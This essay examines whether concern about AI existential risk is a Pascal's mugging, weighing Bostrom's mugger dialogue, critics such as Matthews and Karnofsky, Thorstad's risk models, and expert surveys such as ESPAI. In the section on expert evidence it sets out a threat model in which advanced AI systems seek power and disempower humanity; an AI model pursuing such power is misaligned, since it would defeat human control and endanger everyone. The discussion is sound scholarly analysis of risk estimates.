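The payoff in the AI argument is much better grounded than the mugger's, because it rests partly on the number of stars, which a fundraiser can't change to persuade a sceptical donor. Bostrom still has some freedom, since his estimate ranges from 10^16 to 10^52 lives depending on which future technologies he assumes. He admits that several inputs are debatable, including his assumption that one star in a thousand has a habitable planet, but an error of a few orders of magnitude would still leave an enormous number of lives.

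A more serious doubt about the payoff is that preventing one catastrophe doesn't secure the whole future. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a centre for practical ethics, includes a model that shows how much this can matter. Suppose that every century carries the same existential risk, r, and that life improves steadily for as long as humanity survives, so that the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Let v be the value of the first century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

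fv / r

If r is 20 per cent, removing this century's risk is worth only five times v, because humanity will probably not last long anyway. In this model, a person who thinks the risk is higher should care less about reducing it. The stakes become astronomical again if humanity can get through a dangerous period and then stay safe for a very long time, but that is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

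Matthews complained that computer scientists had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science. Their conflict of interest is a good reason to check their argument, but many doctors are also paid to treat the diseases they warn about. Unlike the mugger, a safety researcher who is right about the danger faces it too.

That leaves the probability, and critics who use the phrase can be making different claims about it. Some think an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Others think one person's effort changes that risk by only a tiny amount, or that the estimates come from reasoning with no track record of evidence. A critic can hold any one of these views and reject the others.

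### Doubting that the catastrophe will happen

In *The Great AI Swindle* (2015), Dylan Evans described worry about unfriendly AI as a kind of foolishness that seems to affect only very intelligent people. He granted that superintelligent machines could be dangerous, but thought that many other risks this century were "more pressing and more probable". That is a reason to work on the other risks first, but it doesn't make AI risk a Pascal's mugging, because a danger can be less likely than others and still have a probability of several per cent.

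A critic can make a stronger case by attacking a particular step in the account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. Many such accounts rely on the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will improve themselves so quickly that they soon far surpass human intelligence. In a podcast interview, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, and the host, Jacob Haimes, discuss reasons to doubt it. If the hypothesis is very unlikely, so is every catastrophe that depends on it, but this argument doesn't apply to catastrophes that could happen with slower progress.

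Even a long chain of doubtful steps doesn't easily produce a probability as small as the mugger's. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and a sceptic gives each a 1 in 10 chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Her probability of catastrophe is then 1 in 100,000. She would need sixteen such steps to reach the 1 in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gave the mugger.

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben gives an example from particle physics where the probability might really be that low. The German chemist Otto Rossler claimed in a lawsuit that the Large Hadron Collider might create a small black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none declared it impossible. If any probability above zero were enough, the physicists should have kept the collider switched off.

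Leben proposes that a danger should count only if its probability passes some threshold of plausibility. He thinks the danger from AI passes, and he is willing to treat the destruction of humanity as an infinite loss, which on its own would imply that nobody should ever build advanced AI. But he also finds it plausible that humanity will be destroyed *without* advanced AI, because people may need superintelligent help to survive some other threat. Since building advanced AI and not building it both risk an infinite loss, he cancels the two losses and compares the ordinary benefits, which favor building AI.

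This is the problem of rival gods again. As with the mugger's threat, finite losses would cancel only if the two sides matched exactly, so someone has to estimate the difference in probability. Defenders of work on AI risk respond to the charge that the probability is vanishingly small by citing such estimates from surveys of machine-learning researchers.

### Doubting that anyone can make a difference

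Matthews wrote his article after attending an effective altruism conference at Google in the summer of 2015. Several people there told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with the danger from AI. Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, reprints the common response to Matthews's doubts, which was that even a "very, very, very small likelihood of us decreasing AI risk" outweighs global poverty because 10^52 future people might depend on it.

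The tiny probability in that response is the chance of making a difference, so the attendees could have given the same response even if they were nearly certain that AI would kill everyone. Matthews replied by imagining a wizard who says that humanity is about to go extinct unless someone gives him $10 to cast a spell. Even a tiny chance that the wizard is telling the truth, multiplied by 10^52 lives, makes the $10 seem worth paying, so the attendees' reasoning could justify almost anything.

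Karnofsky had made a similar objection three years earlier, when GiveWell assessed the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the dangers of AI. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) rejected the argument that even a small chance of the Institute being right was enough reason to support it, and he declined to recommend it. He thought that its claims about the importance of its work were wrong and badly argued, questioned whether its staff and structure suited the task, and worried that it might make a catastrophe more likely. Karnofsky quotes a response to a draft from Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, who generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones that the Institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

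Karnofsky did not think the danger was imaginary. A post on GiveWell's blog, GiveWell (2010), had already described the risks and potential benefits of AI as "enormous" and called it a shame that many people laughed off the subject. It still concluded that donating to the Institute was not a strong way to do good.

Karnofsky's worry about doing harm also affects the expected-value calculation. If a donation is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, its expected effect is zero, however many lives are at stake. If the two chances differ slightly and the donor doesn't know which is larger, astronomical stakes make a wrong choice worse but don't help her decide whether to give.

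Many MIRI supporters apparently accepted much of the criticism and donated anyway. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met relied mainly on the argument that the goal was so important that "even an infinitesimal chance of success" would make MIRI the best charity. For some time, he thought his main disagreement with them was over how to handle Pascal's mugging.

*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* objects that MIRI had "thoroughly disendorsed" the argument from tiny probabilities years before the conference, and Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), wrote that the AI risk movement didn't depend on this argument or use it very often. Yet Matthews and Karnofsky both met people who did use it, and *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay defending work on AI risk, complains about people who argue from a "1 in 1 sextillion chance". Matthews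 was right about the people he quoted, but his objection doesn't apply to anyone who claims a much better chance of making a difference.

### Balfour's mugger

The wizard's magic gives a listener an easy reason to dismiss him. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, has no magic. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint of beer. This Pascal also maximises expected utility, with no upper limit on utility, and he cares about everyone equally.

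The mugger hands Pascal some published work on the future of humanity, including Bostrom's 2013 paper. Pascal checks it online and agrees that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth if humanity avoids extinction. The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He adds that the brewery that makes the beer has a laboratory close to finishing a vaccine, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, and buying another pint would keep the power on.

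Pascal gives the story about the plague a credence of one in a billion. If that part is true, he gives the rest a credence of one in a million. The chance that his pint saves humanity is therefore one in a quadrillion:

10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 lives = 10 lives

He objects that humanity would almost certainly die out at some later point anyway, and puts the chance at 99 per cent. The mugger cuts the expected value to a hundredth, which leaves a tenth of a life. With about 20,000 days in an average life, that is 2,000 days for the price of a pint. (The mugger says 200, but it makes no difference to Pascal, who buys the drink.)

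The mugger did not invent this payoff to win the bet, and the argument does not depend entirely on the distant future. If Pascal counted only the eight billion people alive today, the pint would save eight millionths of a life for £2, or one life for every £250,000. That is far cheaper than strengthening the dam. If the purchase still seems absurd, the problem may be the credences, which Pascal made up on the spot. Even one in a quadrillion may be far too high for a claim made by a stranger who wants a free pint.

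Balfour then removes the mugger from the argument. The mugger warns Pascal that from now on he will be "mugged by the future of humanity itself", because everything he does has some minute chance of causing or preventing extinction. If he drives to one grocery shop, he might collide with an envoy who is about to secure a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely. Pascal replies that going to the other shop could be dangerous too, because he would be helping to keep it in business, and its bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a rash mood. The mugger points out that the two risks are unlikely to be *exactly* equal. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, even a minute difference between them matters more than which shop has the better groceries.

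This half of the dialogue strongly supports the complaint about making a difference. Nuclear war is a real danger rather than a stranger's fantasy, and the argument still works if Pascal thinks it quite likely. Only the chance that his shopping trip affects it has to be tiny. Pointing to a high baseline risk therefore doesn't answer Balfour's mugger.

Balfour doesn't discuss AI, and he doesn't show that a career in AI safety has as little effect as a trip to the shops. Someone who studies a danger full-time should have a better chance of reducing it, and a better idea of whether she is helping or harming, than someone choosing between blue and orange packaging. Her chance may still be too small to rule out the comparison, depending on how much her work achieves.

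### Doubting the evidence

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, also objects to Pascal's made-up credences. In his version of the mugging, a stranger claims to be an alien whose ship has broken down. He says that if someone gives him $20 for repairs, he will come back with a bazillion dollars' worth of resources and bring about utopia. Cohen imagines a planet where everyone believes such claims, and its economy collapses because all its resources go to con artists posing as aliens. So a sensible person asks the stranger for evidence. She tells him that she would gladly help a real alien, but that if she gives her money to an impostor, she will have nothing left when a real alien arrives.

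The reply works even if Cohen's listener is willing to take long shots, because paying people for unsupported stories encourages more such stories. Some people claim that AI will inevitably destroy the world and that working on it can only bring the end closer. Cohen calls both claims "rank speculation" and thinks it is just as plausible that AI will bring about utopia, or that safety research can delay disaster for centuries.

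This is a good reply to somebody who is certain of doom, but it is much less effective against someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, since she already believes that AI will probably turn out well. And if disaster and utopia are equally plausible, it seems worth finding out which is coming. Cohen approves of researchers who develop AI with a strong focus on safety, so he mainly objects to the demand that they stop.

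Matthews complained that the probabilities in these arguments were "literally just made up", and compared two guesses at how much a $1,000 donation to MIRI might reduce the risk. If it cuts the risk by 10^-17 and 10^52 lives are at stake, it saves an expected 10^35 lives. If it cuts the risk by 10^-66, it saves an expected 10^-14 lives. He did not think anyone understood AI well enough to say which guess was closer. Slate Star Codex replied that 10^-66 is too small to be a sensible guess about anything, but less extreme guesses also give very different results. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives at stake, a cut of 10^-10 saves an expected million lives, and a cut of 10^-20 saves an expected ten-thousandth of a life.

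The same concern appears in an email conversation that MIRI (2014) published, where a mock dialogue sums up Karnofsky's preference for proven charities as choosing "pretty good, seriously" over "astronomically good, according to wild speculation". A critic can hold this view without thinking the risk is low. She may have no idea how high it is, and still refuse to give up something known to save lives when nobody can measure the benefit of the alternative.

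Bostrom answers that a danger can be hard to quantify without being negligible. A person who can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion should treat the cave as unsafe. But people know a lot about lions and where they live, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligent machine taking over the world.

Matthews has since changed his mind about part of this. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong in 2015 to dismiss the idea that AI could be hugely important. At the time, he saw himself as a grumpy empiricist and distrusted arguments that needed many leaps of imagination. He also assumed that mainstream computer scientists and financial institutions would be preparing for the danger if it were real. He now thinks they were worse at predicting than he had believed, and that reasoning about AI in advance worked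 "shockingly well in this case".

His retraction is narrow. He still thinks this kind of speculation is fraught with difficulties, and he says his mistake was not a failure to adopt any particular view of how dangerous AI is. The successful forecasts he lists were about AI progress and spending on data centres. They are a reason to take the same people's warnings of catastrophe more seriously, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. He also doesn't take back his objection to the wizard, whose demand for $10 didn't depend on how well the AI forecasts turned out.

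## How are probability estimates meant to answer the charge?

People who work on AI risk usually answer the charge by denying that the probability is small. A typical example is *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, from AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about the subject. According to the article, people who worry about AI think a disaster is quite plausible and perhaps even probable, so they aren't asking anyone to overlook low odds because the outcome would be so terrible.

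Written out as an argument, the reply runs:

1. An appeal is a Pascal's mugging only if it relies on a minute probability.
2. Many people who know the technology well put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 per cent or more.
3. Their judgement is evidence about how large the chance is.
4. So the chance is not minute, and people can weigh this danger as they would weigh any other.

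The summary in Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* ends with a stronger claim, that the chance of *reducing* the risk is more like 1 per cent than astronomically small. Estimates of the baseline risk can't establish that. They are a reply only to critics who think the catastrophe itself is extremely unlikely.

### How small is minute?

In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was in the next decade. They answered 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. None named a 1 in 1 sextillion chance and then appealed to the size of the future. Brennan compares a 10 per cent chance to visiting a library that gives away ice cream one day a week, when you have forgotten which day. The trip may be a waste of time, but nobody would say you had acted on an infinitesimal chance of ice cream. Brennan's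 own guess is lower, at perhaps 1 per cent, roughly the chance that a person has coeliac disease.

Much smaller probabilities than these can justify precautions. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and very few failures lead to a fatal crash, yet airlines make pilots practise for engine failure in a simulator. Astronomers look for asteroids that could wipe out humanity, although the chance of such an impact in any century is around one in a million or lower. Some defenders therefore suggest a cautious threshold of one in a million, above which a risk should not be called a Pascal's mugging.

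The EA Forum's entry on AI safety sets a similar threshold for Pascalian probabilities. It cites a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and describes such figures as at least five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) too high to be Pascalian. That implies a threshold of one in two million or lower.

A fixed probability threshold is safer than one that falls as the stakes rise. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, a flight has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of a serious accident. He suggests this figure as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could destroy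 our species.

The principle is sensible in a cockpit, but Bostrom's mugger could accept it too, because it restates in words the condition for paying him, p(V) > c/V. To rule out paying the mugger, Price also needs his separate advice to listen to experts, insofar as one can tell who they are, because no experts support the mugger.

### Why treat the experts' view as evidence?

Brennan imagines asking engineers who work on electric aeroplanes, sodium-ion batteries or malaria vaccines whether their technology will kill everyone, and the question would baffle them. The engineers who might say yes work on nuclear weapons or bioengineering, which most people want governments to regulate strictly. If many AI researchers also say yes, their field is unlike most others, even if their estimates are rough.

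Price's main example of experts who deserved a hearing comes from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, a rate far closer to the engineers' estimate.

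Price accepts that the comparison with AI is limited. The *Challenger* engineers had worked on the part that failed, whereas AI researchers are predicting the behavior of machines that nobody has built yet, and leading figures in the field disagree. The shuttle also flew often enough for us to check the engineers' estimate afterwards, which we can't do with an estimate of human extinction.

A prediction about an unbuilt machine can still rest on reasons that other people can examine. The case in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile from an organisation that gives career advice, includes four claims that bear on the probability:

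- people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals;
- such systems may be inclined to seek power and disempower humanity;
- they could succeed;
- people might build them without enough safeguards, despite the risks.

A reader who gives each of the four claims a 1 in 3 chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all four together a chance of 1 in 81, or a little over 1 per cent. She may think 1 in 3 is far too high for one of them, but then she is disputing a particular step in the argument, which she could not do with the mugger's claim to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension.

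### Counting only people alive today

The reply can also pass the test that the dam passed and the mugger failed, which was to keep the probability and replace the payoff with one of ordinary size. Suppose we ignore all future generations and count only the roughly 8.3 billion people alive now. Multiplying that number by the chance of extinction gives the expected number of deaths:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
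|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 830 million |
| 1 per cent | 83 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 8.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion (Pascal's credence in the mugger) | less than a millionth of one death |

At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected death toll is higher than the number of people who die from all causes in a typical year. People can find that alarming without believing in space settlement or minds on computers.

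These figures assume that the catastrophe is extinction. Surveys often ask about extinction together with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people might survive, so the answers may overstate the expected deaths. Timing matters less than it might seem, because a catastrophe in 2100 would still kill billions of people, even though most people alive today would already be dead.

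The table also doesn't show how much of the risk anyone can remove. A project that cut a 1 per cent risk by a hundredth, to 0.99 per cent, would save an expected 830,000 people. At the dam's price of $2 million a life, it would be worth up to $1.66 trillion. If it cut the risk by only a billionth, it would save an expected less than a tenth of a life and be worth about $166,000.

### What if the experts are probably wrong?

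A sceptic doesn't have to trust the experts very much for their estimates to affect her own. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the people who say 10 per cent are right, and otherwise assumes that AI cannot cause extinction at all. Her own probability is then

(0.01 × 0.10) + (0.99 × 0) = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent, which still means 8.3 million expected deaths. To get below one in a million, she would have to give the experts less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right.

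Readers of Bostrom's dialogue have reason to be wary of the argument that "you can't be 99.999 per cent sure", because it sounds like the mugger's trick. He also got his way by exploiting Pascal's reluctance to be certain.

It would be the same trick if everyone who predicted a disaster automatically got a weight of 1 per cent. A listener who gives a preacher a 1 per cent chance of being right when he says the world will certainly end next year, and otherwise assumes that the world is safe, has a 1 per cent credence that it will end next year. That is ten times the credence she got from the AI experts, only because the preacher is more extreme. She should give him far less weight, because many people have announced the date of the end of the world and all have been wrong so far.

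The 1 per cent is a judgement about how often people with this kind of knowledge, giving these kinds of reasons, turn out to be right, rather than a figure granted out of modesty. A sceptic may put it lower if she has a reason to. For example, someone with a strong argument that AI could never overpower humanity might well be more than 99.999 per cent sure that the experts are mistaken. As AISafety.info points out, the debate should then be about that reason, and the comparison with Pascal adds nothing to it.

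The argument from present lives differs from the mugger's offer because its payoff is fixed. About 8.3 billion people are alive, whatever credence the sceptic gives the experts. If she gives them a one in a billion chance of being right, the expected toll falls to less than one death, and the argument fails. Bostrom's mugger would respond to such a low probability by promising more. A defender who responded by bringing in 10^52 future people would be doing the same, and the critics would be right to object.

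### A high risk makes the future smaller

Defenders who also want to count future people face an awkward result. Thorstad, who wrote the Oxford Uehiro Centre post about steadily improving centuries, begins his paper *High risk, low reward* with a simpler model, which he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. The risk of extinction, r, is again the same in every century, but now the value of each century that humanity survives, v, is constant too. Nothing after extinction has any value.

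Let S be what humanity gains by surviving the present century. It gets the value of this century, v, and has a 1 − r chance of surviving the next one too, which would be worth S again:

S = v + (1 − r)S

Solving for S, the value of survival, gives v/r, where v is the value of one century of human life and r is the risk per century. Survival is therefore worth only five centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

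Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than v, the value of one century, as Thorstad also argues in *High Risk, Low Reward*, the post based on the paper.

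If we measure the cut in percentage points, the same cut is worth less if pessimists are right about the risk. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent, and half a century when it is 2 per cent.

This helps answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, but it also undoes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than other good causes. Cutting this century's risk by one trillionth of its size is worth a trillionth of a century, or about a hundredth of a life if a century contains ten billion lives. Thorstad remarks that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. The part of the argument that most resembled the mugging was the claim that minute reductions in risk outweigh everything else, and that claim no longer holds.

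To get the astronomical stakes back, a defender has to assume that later centuries will be much safer than this one. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is r this century and falls to a much lower level, q, in every century afterwards, surviving this century is worth v/q, and the gain becomes

fr × v/q = fv × r/q

If the risk is 20 per cent now and 0.1 per cent later, cutting the current risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries of human life, and a higher risk today makes reducing it *more* valuable. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. (The text of Thorstad's paper has 160, but his formula and table both give 16.) If the period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century.

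Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and she can expect a long life afterwards, she should spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Pessimists say that the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, but future technology will be more powerful still. He considers the hope that humanity will grow wiser, and an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, but thinks neither justifies expecting the huge fall in risk that the argument needs. He sets aside the version of the hypothesis that matters most for AI, in which AI itself ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other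 risk.

A constant risk is a strong assumption too. A comment in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, an EA Forum discussion of similar models, points out that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year leaves about a 10^-43 chance of surviving a million years. Assuming such a risk practically rules out a long-lived civilisation from the start.

An uncertain reader could average over both possibilities. If she gives a 10 per cent credence to the risk falling from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent after this century, that scenario alone makes cutting this century's risk by one tenth worth two centuries of human life. But she can always imagine a safer future. If the risk fell to one in a billion per century, the same cut would be worth 20 million centuries, and a credence of 1 in 1,000 would still leave 20,000. The result then depends again on how fast her credence falls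 as the payoff grows, even though she thinks the catastrophe is quite likely. The calculation with 8.3 billion people does not depend on her credences about future risk.

### Why one expert's number is weak evidence

Several prominent people put the risk at about 10 per cent in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He gave this as a personal view and later added that the risk from current models was low.

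The next day, the BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes him as saying a 10 per cent chance "seems not an unreasonable estimate".

Hubinger and Hinton know far more about AI than most people, and a listener who had thought the danger absurd should take it more seriously after hearing them. But these are not two independent estimates of 10 per cent. The presenter had asked Hinton whether he believed there was a "greater than 10% chance", so Hinton was reacting to a number already in the news.

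Hinton also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In the same interview, he said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1 per cent, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). A person can reject one figure without being able to defend another, but it is hard to reject 1 per cent confidently when the alternative is only ten times higher and nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

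The claims also changed as journalists repeated them. Hubinger's 10 per cent was for the next ten years, but a summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* applies it to "this decade", which had about four years left at most. 凤凰网 credited his figure to Coxon. Other warnings had no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers might take that to mean 2 per cent or 30 per cent.

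The L.A. Times notes that some cynics suspect the big AI companies of talking up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. That suspicion doesn't fit Coxon very well, since he had just left his job and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives.

A better reason for caution is that people who work on AI safety are not a representative sample of those who have considered the question. Brennan observes that someone who studies the evidence and expects AI to kill everyone will get a job trying to prevent it, while someone who expects it to automate software engineering will do something else. People in safety jobs then spend their days with colleagues who agree with them, and an estimate of 50 per cent can seem moderate when those colleagues say 99 per cent.

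Polling researchers who work on AI risk can give biased estimates. A comment in *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares relying on the views of long-term AI researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind to citing specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom are theists, as evidence that most philosophers are theists. When a survey of AI-risk researchers produced surprisingly high estimates, one commenter in *existential risk from ai survey results* suspected that people with high estimates were over-represented. Respondents might also have been influenced by an online discussion of the survey, or by knowing that its author thought the risk was high.

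Defenders therefore prefer to cite surveys of machine-learning researchers in general. Most of them entered the field to build useful systems or understand how learning works, and surveyors select them because they have published research, regardless of their views on extinction. They also have a professional interest in their field's reputation, so we have less reason to suspect them of exaggerating when they say AI might end in catastrophe.

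Such a sample can still be skewed. According to the same comment about OpenAI and DeepMind, only about 17 per cent of the researchers invited to one AI Impacts survey responded, and people who worry about AI may be more eager to answer questions about it. Skill at training AI models also doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting their effects on the world.

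## What do surveys of machine-learning researchers report?

Defenders mostly rely on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That is a quadrillion times the probability that Pascal, in Bostrom's story, gave to the mugger keeping his promise.

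### Who answers, and what they see

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected about 21,800 names from papers and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They got 2,778 replies from the working addresses, a response rate of 15 per cent. They had first offered one small group $50 to take part and another group nothing. The group offered money replied much more often, so they extended the offer to everyone.

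The full set of questions would take too long to answer, so each respondent gets a random selection. The people who answer any one question are therefore a random sample of everyone taking part. AI Impacts can also word the same question differently for different groups to see whether the wording changes the answers.

Nearly every respondent answers two questions that mention extinction. In one, they must assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

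The other question has three versions, and each person sees only one. In the general version, respondents give the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. About half of the respondents saw this version in 2023. A quarter saw one about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, and the remaining quarter saw the general version with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

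### The four rounds

| Answers collected | Venues | Median risk (per cent) | Mean risk (per cent) | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | not asked | not asked | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 2 | 5 | 15.7 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 5 | 16.2 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 10 | 18.3 | 2042 | 2098 |

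The two risk columns show answers to the general version, from 149 people in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023. The 2016 survey included only the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and the median answer was 5 per cent.

AI Impacts published the December 2024 round in September 2026, when the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the results. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 1,489 researchers gave a mean probability of 18.2 per cent. Of these researchers, 51 per cent gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

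Researchers' views changed much less between the last two rounds than the doubling of the median suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version, October 2025) gives the share of 2023 respondents who put the risk at 10 per cent or more. It was 47 per cent for the general question, 51 per cent for the question about losing control and 41 per cent for the question about the next 100 years. The average, weighted by the number of people who saw each question, is about 47 per cent.

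People tend to give round numbers, and few seem to have answered 7 or 8 per cent. The median therefore jumped from 5 to 10 per cent when the share of respondents answering 10 or more rose past half, from 47 to 51 per cent. The mean across the three versions rose only from about 16.6 to 18.2 per cent.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

Suppose nine researchers give these answers, in per cent:

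0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 70

The median is the middle answer, 5. The mean is the total, 148, divided by nine, or about 16.4. Both are close to the real figures for 2023. Nobody can answer below zero, so the least worried researcher is only 5 points below the median, while the most worried is 65 points above it. The two highest answers account for 110 of the 148 points. If the most worried researcher went from 70 to 100, the mean would rise to 19.8 and the median would still be 5.

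The reply to the mugging charge works only if many experts put the chance at 1 per cent or more, so it has to rely on the median estimate rather than the mean. If 84 out of 100 researchers answered 0 and the other 16 answered 100, the mean would be 16 per cent even though most of them dismissed the danger completely. A median of 5 per cent rules out such a split, because at least half of the respondents must have answered 5 or more.

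Someone who can't tell which researchers to believe, and gives each of them the same chance of being right, should take the mean of their answers as her own credence. But a few extreme answers can inflate the mean. One respondent who is certain that the world will end adds more to the total than nine who each say 10 per cent.

The median also doesn't show how many people think the danger is negligible. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the general version in 2023 ran from 0 to 70 per cent, so at least one respondent in twenty must have answered 0 or a number that rounds to it.

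We can use the spread of answers to estimate roughly how many researchers answered close to zero. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of answers spans 19 percentage points. Since the median is 5 per cent and people favor round numbers, that half probably runs from 1 to 20 per cent. If so, about a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less. For the version about the next 100 years, the middle half spans 19.9 points, which suggests that a quarter answered 0.1 per cent or less.

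It would therefore be wrong to say experts agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is more than minute. Some may give it about as little credence as Pascal should have given the Operator of the Seventh Dimension. We can't tell how many, because a respondent who enters 0 may think a catastrophe is impossible or only that its probability is below 1%.

### "A 10 per cent chance that it kills us all"

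The survey question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, though people often shorten the result to a chance of extinction. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost any say over what happens to them could count. AI Impacts used the broader wording because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, whether or not everyone died.

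AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says nobody knows how respondents divide their probability between literal extinction and the other outcome. It cites some evidence that extinction's share is low. Several respondents wrote about other catastrophes in their comments, and AI researchers seem to discuss other dangers more than extinction.

This affects the expected number of deaths. Suppose a researcher answers 10 per cent, but thinks that four out of five of these catastrophes would leave people alive. Her probability of extinction is then 2 per cent, and the expected toll among people alive today falls from 830 million to 166 million. That is still large enough that the argument doesn't depend on an inflated payoff, but anyone who quotes the higher figure overstates the toll by a factor of five.

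The general version also has no time limit, whereas Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was for extinction within a decade. A researcher could answer 10 per cent in ESPAI and still think Hubinger's estimate was much too high, because she expects the danger to come a century from now or expects people to survive it.

### A median is not a consensus

AI researchers disagree about the risk, although people often mistakenly report the medians of 5 and 10 per cent as if they were a consensus. In 2023, answers to the general version of the question ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Half of the respondents could have given very different answers without changing the median, provided they stayed on the same side of it.

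Many individual researchers were also uncertain whether the outcome would be good or bad. In the 2023 round, 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good one.

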